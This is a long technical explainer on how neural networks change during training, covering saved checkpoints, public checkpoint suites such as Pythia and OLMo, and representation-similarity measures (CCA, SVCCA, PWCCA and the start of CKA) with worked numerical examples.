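# How neural networks change during training: evidence from saved checkpoints, representation similarity and gradients

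## Checkpoints, activations and what it means to compare them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the procedure that sets them. Most research on networks examines them after training, but some researchers study the training run itself. They save copies of the network at intervals, record what each copy computes on the same inputs, and measure what changed from one copy to the next. They hope to learn when a network acquires an ability and where in the network that ability is located.

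### What happens in a training run

The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. Each of the layer's outputs is called a neuron. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category. A language model takes in text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

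The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are on a batch of training examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short distance against its slope, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and the learning rate η scales the move. Adam, a widely used variant, also scales each weight's move using running averages of past gradients. One update of the weights is a step, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data, so these differ between two runs with the same code and data but different seeds.

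The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of language models, for studies of training. The models trained for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). That is about 2.1 million tokens per step and just under 300 billion in total. Their text collection, the Pile, holds 334 billion tokens, so these models stopped short of one epoch. A second set of models trained for about one and a half epochs on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, which holds 207 billion tokens.

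A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Most public checkpoints contain only the weights. Resuming an interrupted run also requires the optimizer's running averages, and some research software saves more. In *Pico*, Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025) describe a training library that saves the weights, the optimizer state, the activations and gradients, and the batch of data that produced them. They acknowledge that saving all this frequently takes considerably more storage and computation.

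### Weights, gradients and activations

Weights are the easiest of the three to follow, because a checkpoint already contains them and no data is needed. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used 32 checkpoints to track the matrix that turns a language model's last hidden layer into a score for each token. However, different weights can define the same function, so two checkpoints can have very different weights and still behave identically. He and colleagues point to an exact case in the models they studied. Just before that matrix, the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Doubling the gain and bias for one coordinate and halving the matching column of the matrix leaves every output unchanged.

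Gradients show which way the data is pushing the weights at a given moment. They are lost after each step unless someone saves them, and EleutherAI did not save them for its Pythia models. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead subtracts each Pythia checkpoint from the one 1,000 steps later. The difference is the sum of a thousand updates, in which opposing changes cancel, so it is a rough proxy for the update at any one step. The paper also analyses raw gradients from the Pico models, but it treats the two analyses as separate tests and does not compare their numbers directly.

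Activations are the values of a network's neurons for a particular input. They show what the network does with that input, and a researcher can compute them years later by running any saved checkpoint. Most methods for comparing stages of training compare activations, so their results depend on the inputs used.

### The activation matrix

We feed a checkpoint a fixed list of n inputs, called the reference inputs. For a layer with p neurons, the activations form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, which is the layer's representation. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations for all the inputs. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used 627 English sentences as reference inputs for several models, including a Pythia model with 160 million parameters (weights).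 Each layer of that model has 768 neurons, so its representation at each checkpoint is a 627 × 768 matrix.

A language model produces one list of activations per token, so researchers must choose how to combine them into one row per sentence, and even small choices can change a similarity score. De Varda and colleagues averaged over the sentence's tokens. They left out the first token, and also the last when it was punctuation or a special symbol, because in most models the activations there were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and inflated the results.

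Two matrices are comparable when their rows refer to the same inputs in the same order. Their columns need not correspond, or even be equal in number, so the same methods can compare two checkpoints, two layers or two networks of different widths.

### Why neurons do not line up

The numbering of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two runs from different seeds to end up with their neurons in the same order, so comparing neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in the other, and so on, doesn't work.

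Matching each neuron to its most similar counterpart would fix that, but it would not undo a rotation. If the activation matrix X is multiplied by a rotation matrix Q, the next layer can compensate by changing its weights from W to QᵀW, since (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW. The table shows the activations of a two-neuron layer on three inputs, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
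|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Before the rotation, neuron 1 responds equally to A and C and does not respond to B. Afterward, it separates A from B and does not respond to C. No single neuron on the right matches one on the left, but the distances between the inputs are still 1.41 between A and B, and 1 between C and either of them. The next layer can extract the same information from either version. A similarity score is invariant to such a change if its value is the same before and after. Similarity scores differ mainly in which changes they are invariant to.

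However, a rotation changes the result when each neuron then passes separately through a nonlinear function, as in the inner layers of a transformer (the architecture of current language models). No such function applies in the transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. De Varda and colleagues tested whether individual neurons mean anything even there. Across pairs of language models, they used some of the sentences to match each neuron in one model to its most correlated neuron in the other, then measured the correlation on the rest. It averaged 0.27, and 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's activations. This small drop appeared in all twelve pairs. Two Pythia models that differed only in their seed reached 0.30. In every case, a rotation fitted to maximize the match produced a much closer match than the original neurons did.

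So neurons are not wholly interchangeable, and a score that ignores rotation loses a little information. One-to-one matching loses more, because it misses most of what two networks share. Neurons are easier to match between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run, since each step changes the weights only slightly and neuron 1 is still recognizable at the next step. Over a hundred thousand steps, that continuity is much weaker evidence that a neuron has kept its role.

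### Which checkpoints, which inputs, compared with what

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: one before training, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to the end. When the step number doubles between checkpoints, each gap is as long as all the training before it. This spacing suits a process that changes quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

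Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss rapid changes early in training. He and colleagues found that the most concentrated reorganization of Pythia's output matrix happened between about step 512 and step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. Thirty-two evenly spaced checkpoints would be some 4,600 steps apart and would miss it entirely. They placed 20 of their 32 checkpoints before step 10,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares several model families, samples about 20 checkpoints per model at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for abilities that emerge over hundreds of billions of tokens, but in Pythia it amounts to more than 9,000 steps.

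The available compute usually determines how many checkpoints a study analyzes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 checkpoints for the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, but only 20 for the larger ones. To test whether a result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, researchers can repeat the analysis with fewer of them, as *Mode Dynamics* (2026) does with every second, fifth and tenth checkpoint of a small model. If the public checkpoints are too far apart, researchers can train a new model. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) supplements the multilingual BLOOM models with a purpose-built one of about 257 million parameters, saved at powers of two and every 5,000 steps.

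A comparison of activations also depends on the inputs. Pico's software records activations on the current training batch by default and, optionally, on a fixed evaluation batch. The training batch changes along with the network, so a difference between two checkpoints may come from either. A fixed batch removes this ambiguity but can only show differences on the kinds of input it contains. Two checkpoints may have similar activations on ordinary sentences and very different ones on arithmetic. The untrained network at step 0 is a useful control. For example, He and colleagues also trained linear probes (simple classifiers that test what information a layer's activations make available) on the step-0 model to measure how much a probe could extract before any learning.

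Researchers commonly compare a checkpoint with the last one in its run, with the one before it, or with a run from a different seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) make all three comparisons in *PolyPythias*. They compare a model's multiple-choice answers at each checkpoint with its answers at the last one, which shows how close it is to its final state. This curve always ends in perfect agreement, so only its shape is informative. They also fit probes to successive checkpoints and measure the angle between the probes, which shows how fast the representation is changing. A layer can change a lot without getting closer to its final state. The measured speed also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, and in Pythia the first gap covers one update while the last covers a thousand. Finally, they compare runs with different seeds to separate what training reliably produces from what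 is particular to one run.

An early checkpoint from a long run is an unsafe substitute for a finished model trained on less data. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained on only 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints scored consistently lower on general benchmarks and on mathematics. They were taken before the long run's learning-rate schedule had finished, while the shorter runs had completed theirs.

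### The public checkpoint suites

Few academic groups can afford to train a large language model just to study how it learns. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that developing its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Most researchers therefore depend on checkpoints released by a few organizations.

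Before Pythia, few checkpoints of language models were public. Biderman and colleagues counted those available for the least-covered model in each family and found one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. EleutherAI released 154 for every Pythia model and trained all sizes on the same data in the same order. It also published tools that reconstruct the exact batch at any step, so researchers can connect a change in the network to the text that preceded it. The original models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and models with 14 million and 31 million were added later.

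Pythia has only one run per size on each version of the data, so a finding may be specific to that run rather than true of language models in general. MultiBERTs (2022) had addressed this problem for BERT, an older kind of model that reads a whole sentence at once, with 25 runs from different seeds. Only five of those runs have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each. PolyPythias adds nine seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 45 new runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves also differ between seeds.

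The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are larger and closer to current practice. OLMo-2 comes in sizes that include 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Olmo 3, from late 2025, comes in 7 and 32 billion, and Ettinger and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints from every stage: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, further training on 100 billion tokens of selected data, an extension to long documents, and the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, which is why He and colleagues did not use it. The 7-billion model trains on roughly 4 billion tokens in those steps, and Pythia's output matrix had already reorganized by that point. OLMo-2's 1-billion model has a separate early-training release, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses.

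| Suite | Parameters | Intermediate checkpoints | Particular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | One size, BERT-base | 28 per run, for 5 of 25 runs | Variation between seeds |
| Pythia (2023) | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | Dense early coverage, known data order |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run | Ten seeds per size, counting Pythia's own |
| DataDecide (2025) | 4 million to 1 billion | More than 30,000 in total | Effect of the training data |
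| Pico (2025) | 11 to 570 million | Weights, gradients and activations | Direct study of gradients |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | All stages of training | Recent training methods at scale |

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different text collections, so that others can vary the data while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. The Pico suite, also released in 2025, has four models, each trained for 125,000 steps. He and colleagues (2026) added checkpoints from 31-million-parameter runs in which they changed only the learning rate of the output matrix. These runs are a controlled experiment, whereas most suites only permit observation. Checkpoints from some other open models are too infrequent for studying early training. SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart, and TinyLlama's first is from step 5,000.

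The weights at a checkpoint's public address can change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that this happened to Pythia's 14- and 31-million-parameter models in February 2026. *PolyPythias* lists the address of the 14-million-parameter model as its seed 0, the run against which it measures the other seeds. A study of either model that gives only the model's name may no longer be reproducible, so researchers would do well to record the exact version they downloaded.

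### From image classifiers to language models

Interest in the inside of networks is much older than any of these suites. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the 1980s and mentions a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. The modern work began with image classifiers. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the layers of one such network respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. The 2017 paper that introduced SVCCA, a method for comparing whole layers through the directions they share, also applied it mainly to image classifiers. Image classifiers were convenient because a laboratory could train one itself, save it as often as it liked, and use the standard test images as reference inputs.

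Language models became the main subject of this research as the transformer, also introduced in 2017, spread through the field. Most early studies of their training used models or checkpoints that outside researchers could not obtain, which Biderman and colleagues gave as a reason for building Pythia. Public suites now provide checkpoints for small and medium-sized models, and researchers now study post-training as well as pretraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, follows OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining and then examines checkpoints from Tülu 3.1, a model trained to follow instructions. Most developers who publish a model's weights still publish only the final ones. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own, has no public version from before its instruction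 training, let alone a series of checkpoints.

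## How SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA compare two layers

Neurons in two networks rarely match one to one, so a useful comparison has to treat each layer as a whole. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, does this by comparing weighted sums of neurons. Like a single neuron, a weighted sum has one value for each reference input. CCA finds the weighted sum from each layer whose values correlate most strongly with the other's across the inputs, then the next-best pair, and so on. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied CCA to trained networks after first discarding each layer's weakest directions. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) proposed a weighted average of the correlations instead.

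*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) illustrates the benefit with two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers' most active neurons do not correspond, but in each of the two best-matched pairs of weighted sums, the two sums are nearly identical across the images. The sums also vary with category, as one pair is negative for one category and the other is positive for two different ones.

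### The steps of CCA

Let X be the activation matrix of a layer with p neurons, and Y the activation matrix of a layer with q neurons, both recorded on the same n inputs.

1. Center the data by subtracting each column's mean from it. Correlation concerns how values vary together around their means, so a constant offset should not count.
2. Compute the covariances within each layer, P = XᵀX/n and R = YᵀY/n, and between the layers, C = XᵀY/n.
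3. Whiten each layer, which means replacing X with XP^(−1/2) and Y with YR^(−1/2). Every column of a whitened layer has a variance of 1, and no two of its columns correlate.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of the covariance between the whitened layers, M = P^(−1/2) C R^(−1/2) = UΛVᵀ.
5. Read the singular values on the diagonal of Λ as correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … There are as many as the smaller layer has neurons, and each lies between 0 and 1.

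The singular values are correlations for the following reason. If w and s hold the weights of the two sums, the correlation between Xw and Ys is

wᵀCs / (√(wᵀPw) · √(sᵀRs)).

Substituting w = P^(−1/2)u and s = R^(−1/2)v turns the correlation into uᵀMv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Its largest value is the largest singular value of M, which occurs when u and v are the matching singular vectors. The second singular value is the highest correlation between a new pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and each later singular value is the highest correlation between a pair uncorrelated with all earlier pairs. The sum XP^(−1/2)uᵢ is the i-th canonical direction of the first layer, which has one value for each of the n inputs.

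Geometrically, a neuron's n activations are the coordinates of an arrow in n-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of a layer's neurons form a subspace, such as a line or a plane. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two layers' subspaces. A correlation of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and a correlation of 0 means the remaining directions are perpendicular.

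Multiplying X by any invertible matrix doesn't change its subspace, so the correlations stay the same. Such multiplications include reordering neurons, rotating them, and scaling them by different amounts. Morcos and colleagues consider this invariance well suited to networks because a layer's activations usually pass through another linear map before the network uses them. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report the objection that training itself is not invariant to these transformations.

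Step 3 fails if one neuron is an exact combination of others or outputs zero for every input, because P then has no inverse square root. Software commonly adds a small constant to the diagonal of P to avoid this. Klabunde and colleagues recommend ridge CCA, a regularized version, when neurons nearly duplicate one another.

### A worked example

Suppose we record the activations of a two-neuron layer on four reference inputs, at an early and a late checkpoint. The activations follow three patterns: a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1). Each pattern averages zero, and no two correlate. The two neurons' activations are 3a and b at the early checkpoint, and 3a and c at the late one.

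| Input | Early neuron 1 (3a) | Early neuron 2 (b) | Late neuron 1 (3a) | Late neuron 2 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The columns are already centered. Within each layer, the neurons have variances of 9 and 1 and a covariance of 0, so P and R are both diagonal matrices with entries 9 and 1. Between the layers, the only nonzero covariance is the 9 between the two copies of 3a. Whitening divides the first neuron in each layer by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. M then has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5.

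Pattern a accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each layer and did not change between the early checkpoint and the late one. Yet the layers are only half alike by mean correlation, because whitening scales every direction to the same variance, which erases the difference in size between 3a and b. In a real layer with hundreds of neurons, many directions may contain little but noise, and each counts as much in the mean as a direction that the network's answers depend on.

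### SVCCA removes the weak directions first

SVCCA deals with this problem by shortening each layer before step 3. A singular value decomposition of the centered X gives the layer's directions of greatest variation, in order, with a singular value for the size of each. Raghu and colleagues keep the top directions that together explain 99 per cent of the variance, do the same for Y, run CCA on what remains, and average the correlations:

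SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k,

where k is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. The paper's formula divides by the size of the smaller layer, which could also mean its size before truncation. However, the text describes the score as an average over aligned directions, and Klabunde and colleagues define it as ordinary mean CCA on the shortened layers. No auxiliary network has to be trained for each comparison, so the method is cheap. Raghu and colleagues could therefore compare every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network, and they found that layers near the input generally settled first.

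In the worked example, the singular values of each layer are 6 and 2, the lengths of its two columns. The variance along each direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, 36 or 4. With a 99 per cent threshold, SVCCA keeps both directions and equals 0.5, the same as mean CCA. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent leaves only the first direction and raises SVCCA to 1.

The paper's main text describes the threshold as a share of variance, but the formula in its appendix keeps enough directions to reach 99 per cent of the sum of the singular values, without squaring them. Under the appendix's rule, the first direction in the example accounts for 6/8, or 75 per cent, so a 90 per cent threshold would keep both directions. Variance uses the squared singular values, which gives more weight to the large ones, so the appendix's rule always keeps at least as many directions as the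 variance rule, and sometimes far more. For example, if a layer has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the first direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance but only half the sum of the singular values. With a 99 per cent threshold, the variance rule keeps one direction and the appendix's rule keeps 99. A researcher therefore needs to know both the rule and the percentage to reproduce an SVCCA score.

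Raghu and colleagues justify truncation with a hypothetical example. They compare a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers, each of which has 50 dimensions that line up perfectly with the smaller layer. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one large layer and different but useful in the other. CCA gives fifty correlations of 1 in both comparisons, even though the shared directions describe everything of value in the noisy layer but only part of what is valuable in the other. If the noise is weak, truncation reduces the noisy layer to about 50 dimensions and leaves the other at 200.

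The number of directions kept differs between the two cases, but the SVCCA score is still 1 in both because it averages over the smaller layer's 50 directions. Truncation does change the score when both layers contain noise. If two 200-neuron layers share 50 directions and each has 150 directions of weak, unrelated noise, then, ignoring chance correlations, their mean CCA is 50/200, or 0.25, while their SVCCA is 1.

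Truncation also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. Raghu and colleagues describe the method in their abstract as invariant to affine transformations (any invertible linear change plus a constant shift), but Klabunde and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant only to rotations and reflections, to a constant shift, and to scaling the whole layer by one factor. In the worked example, suppose the late layer's neurons were a and 3c instead of 3a and c, a change the next layer's weights could undo exactly. CCA would still give correlations of 1 and 0. With a 90 per cent variance threshold, however, SVCCA would keep a from the early layer and c from the late one, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.

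### Convolutional layers and the Fourier shortcut

Most of the networks in the 2017 paper are convolutional. They slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 neurons. To compare the same layer at two checkpoints, Raghu and colleagues treat each grid position as an extra reference input, since each position receives a different patch of the image. The matrix then has only 64 columns. Positions in two different layers have no natural correspondence, so comparing different layers requires a separate column for every position in every channel. With 65,536 columns, the covariance matrix has more than four billion entries.

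A discrete Fourier transform makes the large comparison affordable. It rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform acts as a kind of rotation, so it preserves the canonical correlations. The shortcut needs two assumptions:

- The dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, with the pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge.
- Every layer below the ones being compared is a convolution or pooling layer that wraps around at the edges in the same way.

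Under these assumptions, the covariance between two grid positions depends only on the displacement between them. The Fourier transform makes a matrix with this structure diagonal, so activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated. The full covariance matrix then splits into one small block per frequency, with a row and a column for each channel. In the example above, 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64 replace the matrix of four billion entries and hold about a thousandth as many numbers. For k channels on an m × m grid, Raghu and colleagues estimate that the amount of computation drops from the order of (km²)^2.5 to km log m + m²k^2.5. The dominant term shrinks by a factor of m³, or about 33,000 for a 32 × 32 grid.

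Ordinary image collections do not contain every shifted copy, and many networks pad the edges of an image with zeros instead of wrapping around. Raghu and colleagues tested one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found that the covariance matrix after the Fourier transform was exactly diagonal with the shifted copies and approximately diagonal without them. The calculation is therefore exact only under the assumptions and approximate for most real data.

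They used the shortcut to correlate each layer of the ImageNet network with the output score for a single category. Sensitivity to fire trucks appeared in earlier layers than sensitivity to four breeds of dog. Raghu describes this as the network learning fire trucks faster, but the comparison is across layers, so it doesn't show when in training either category was learned.

The researchers later found simpler ways to compare convolutional layers. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code that accompanies both papers, includes tutorials. One of them, *CCA for Convolutional Layers* on notebook.community, treats grid positions as extra inputs when two layers have grids of the same size. In its example, 1,000 images and a 16 × 16 grid give 256,000 rows for 64 channels. Leaving out half the rows barely changes the correlations. For grids of different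 sizes, the tutorial either averages each channel over its positions or interpolates the smaller grid to the size of the larger. Averaging is easiest, and Morcos and colleagues used it to compare their image classifiers, but it discards information about where in the image a filter responded.

### Keeping 25 directions out of 512

A high correlation does not prove that a network uses a direction. To test whether it does, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, ran SVCCA on the same layer of both, and ranked the directions. They then projected the layer's activations onto the top k directions, which discarded the rest. They passed the result to the remaining layers and measured accuracy without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

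For comparison, Raghu and colleagues kept k individual neurons, chosen either at random or by highest activation. With either method, they needed far more than 25 neurons to match the SVCCA directions. They also projected the layer onto the top directions and then onto the neurons that contributed most to them. Even 100 neurons could not preserve the accuracy of the first 20 directions. They conclude that each of those directions is spread over at least five neurons on average.

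This is good evidence that the useful activity in the layer occupies few dimensions and does not line up with individual neurons. It is weaker evidence for SVCCA itself. Both baselines consist of single neurons, so the test does not show whether the directions of greatest variance would have done as well without the CCA step. The test also used a layer near the output of a network with ten categories. The last set of weights computes only ten scores, so it can draw on at most ten directions of the layer that feeds it, which makes a small number unsurprising in that part of the network.

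Raghu and colleagues also used the directions to compress networks. If T is a matrix that projects a layer's n activations x onto k directions, the next layer's product Wx becomes (WTᵀ)(Tx), which takes roughly k/n of the computation. They reduced five successive layers near the output to 35 per cent of their original size with almost no loss of accuracy. They found these directions by comparing each layer with the network's own output scores, which worked better than comparing it with a network from another seed.

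### Directions that settle and directions that keep changing

SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction that survives truncation. Morcos and colleagues doubted that these directions were equally important. They used checkpoints from CIFAR-10 classifiers and recurrent language models to compare a layer at many steps of training with the same layer at the end. When a network's performance had reached its final level, many of the canonical correlations with the final layer were still far from their final values. The representation was still changing in ways that made little difference to performance.

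They then separated the stable part from the unstable part. They ran CCA between an early checkpoint and the one halfway through training, took the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest, and compared each set with the layer at other steps. The top 100 remained highly correlated with the layer throughout training, while the bottom 100 soon lost their correlation with it. Because the ranking uses the halfway checkpoint, the contrast at that step is guaranteed, so only the other steps count as evidence.

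Morcos and colleagues call the stable directions signal and the unstable ones noise. Their experiment shows that the directions differ in stability, but it is only indirect evidence that the unstable ones are noise. They did not remove the bottom 100 directions and measure accuracy, as Raghu and colleagues had done with their projections. A direction could keep changing because it contains nothing useful, or because the network is still refining something that doesn't show up in its overall accuracy, such as its handling of rare inputs.

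### Projection-weighted CCA

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights its correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let z₁, …, zₚ be the layer's neurons, each a column of the centered X. The raw weight of direction i is

α̃ᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, z₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, z₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, zₚ⟩|,

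where ⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the two lists of values. Dividing each raw weight by the total gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is

PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …

In the worked example, a and b both have length 2, so the early layer's canonical directions are a/2 and b/2. The dot products of a/2 with 3a and b are 6 and 0, so the first raw weight is 6. The dot products of b/2 with 3a and b are 0 and 2, so the second is 2. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and PWCCA is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Pattern a has 90 per cent of the variance but a weight of 0.75 because the formula adds absolute values rather than squares.

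| Score for the worked example | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, both directions kept | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 90 per cent variance threshold | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 |

All the weights come from the first layer, so swapping the layers can change the score. If the late layer's neurons were a and c instead of 3a and c, the correlations would stay at 1 and 0. Weights from the early layer would still give 0.75, but weights from the late layer would be equal and would give 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that PWCCA is not a true distance because of this asymmetry. A study that compares checkpoints with the final network should therefore state whether the weights came from the checkpoint or the final network. Not all software follows the original definition. RDocumentation's *pwcca* describes a function that returns the same value in both directions.

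PWCCA is also sensitive to how activity is distributed over neurons. A direction that one neuron carries alone, with a dot product of 1, has a raw weight of 1. If a 45-degree rotation spreads it equally over two neurons, the dot products are 0.71 each and the raw weight is 1.41. A rotation that spreads some directions more than others therefore changes the weights and the score. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list PWCCA as not invariant to rotation. They also list it as not invariant to reordering the neurons, but that appears to be a mistake, since reordering them only changes the order of the terms in a sum.

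To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions were signal, which was rotated in the second layer, and the rest were independent noise. As the share of signal fell, mean CCA increasingly underestimated what the two layers had in common. PWCCA stayed largely steady, and SVCCA came between them. However, Morcos and colleagues made the noise weaker than the signal. They defend this choice by pointing out that networks tolerate the removal of their smallest weights, but the test cannot show that weak directions in a real network are unimportant.

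### The same two layers, scored four ways

The differences are just as large with real networks. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the first tutorial for the published code, compares a 500-neuron layer in two networks trained separately on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The reference inputs are the 10,000 test images. The tutorial also scores two random matrices of the same size to show what each method gives for unrelated data.

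| Score | Two trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions kept | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same pair of layers scores from 0.41 to 0.96 depending on the summary, so a CCA score means little without the method and a baseline. The random matrices score above zero because CCA selects the best of many combinations, some of which correlate by chance. SVCCA has the lowest baseline because it gives CCA only 20 directions per layer to combine. Chance correlations shrink as the number of inputs grows, and notebook.community recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons. Plain CCA would be useless with fewer inputs than neurons, as in the earlier matrix of 627 sentences by 768 neurons.

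Random numbers are also a lenient baseline. Two untrained networks that receive the same images have partly similar activations, because both depend on the same pixels. In a control experiment by Morcos and colleagues, untrained image classifiers with different seeds had a CCA distance of about 0.63 to 0.67, or a similarity of 0.33 to 0.37. The step-0 checkpoint is therefore a better baseline than random numbers.

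The tutorial also departs from the 99 per cent rule by using 20 directions. It reports that they explain 51 per cent of the variance, but its code, like the 2017 appendix, adds up the singular values without squaring them, so the true share is larger. Morcos and colleagues mention a more formal way to choose the number, Bartlett's test, which estimates how many of the correlations are too high to be due to chance. They did not use it because it has to be repeated for each candidate number and takes a lot of computation. The test also would not show which directions matter to the network, since a correlation can be statistically significant in a direction that the network never uses. The tutorial describes both SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics and warns that low variance may not indicate noise in every network, for example when neurons have activation functions that level off at a maximum. Such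 a neuron can stay near that maximum most of the time and vary little, yet still affect the output.

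## Centered kernel alignment, and tests of which similarity scores to trust

CCA gives the same correlations after any invertible linear change to a layer's activations, such as a rotation or a separate rescaling of each neuron. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that this invariance is too broad. They proved that a score with this property cannot distinguish layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are reference inputs. They instead proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA has since become a standard tool for comparing networks, though other researchers have found weaknesses in it too.

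### Why CCA fails when inputs are few

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers with p neurons on the same n inputs, and suppose both have rank n, which requires p to be at least n. Let Z be any third representation. By the theorem, if applying an invertible linear map to the first layer never changes a score s, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

1. Start with p = n. X and Y are then square matrices with independent rows, so both have inverses.
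2. Let A = X⁻¹Y. Then XA = Y, and A is invertible because X and Y are.
3. The score ignores invertible maps, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).
4. If p is larger than n, add p − n rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible. The same argument applies, and the first n rows again give XA = Y.

The proof doesn't depend on what the layers compute, so X could come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. Setting Z equal to X gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X), so the random layer gets the same similarity score with X as X gets with itself.

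Weighted sums of n independent columns can produce any list of n values, so every layer with n independent columns spans the same n-dimensional space. CCA compares only the subspaces that layers span, so it cannot tell these layers apart. Centering removes one dimension, so for CCA the problem begins at n − 1 independent directions. SVCCA can avoid it by discarding directions, but then it loses the full invariance. More inputs would help, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

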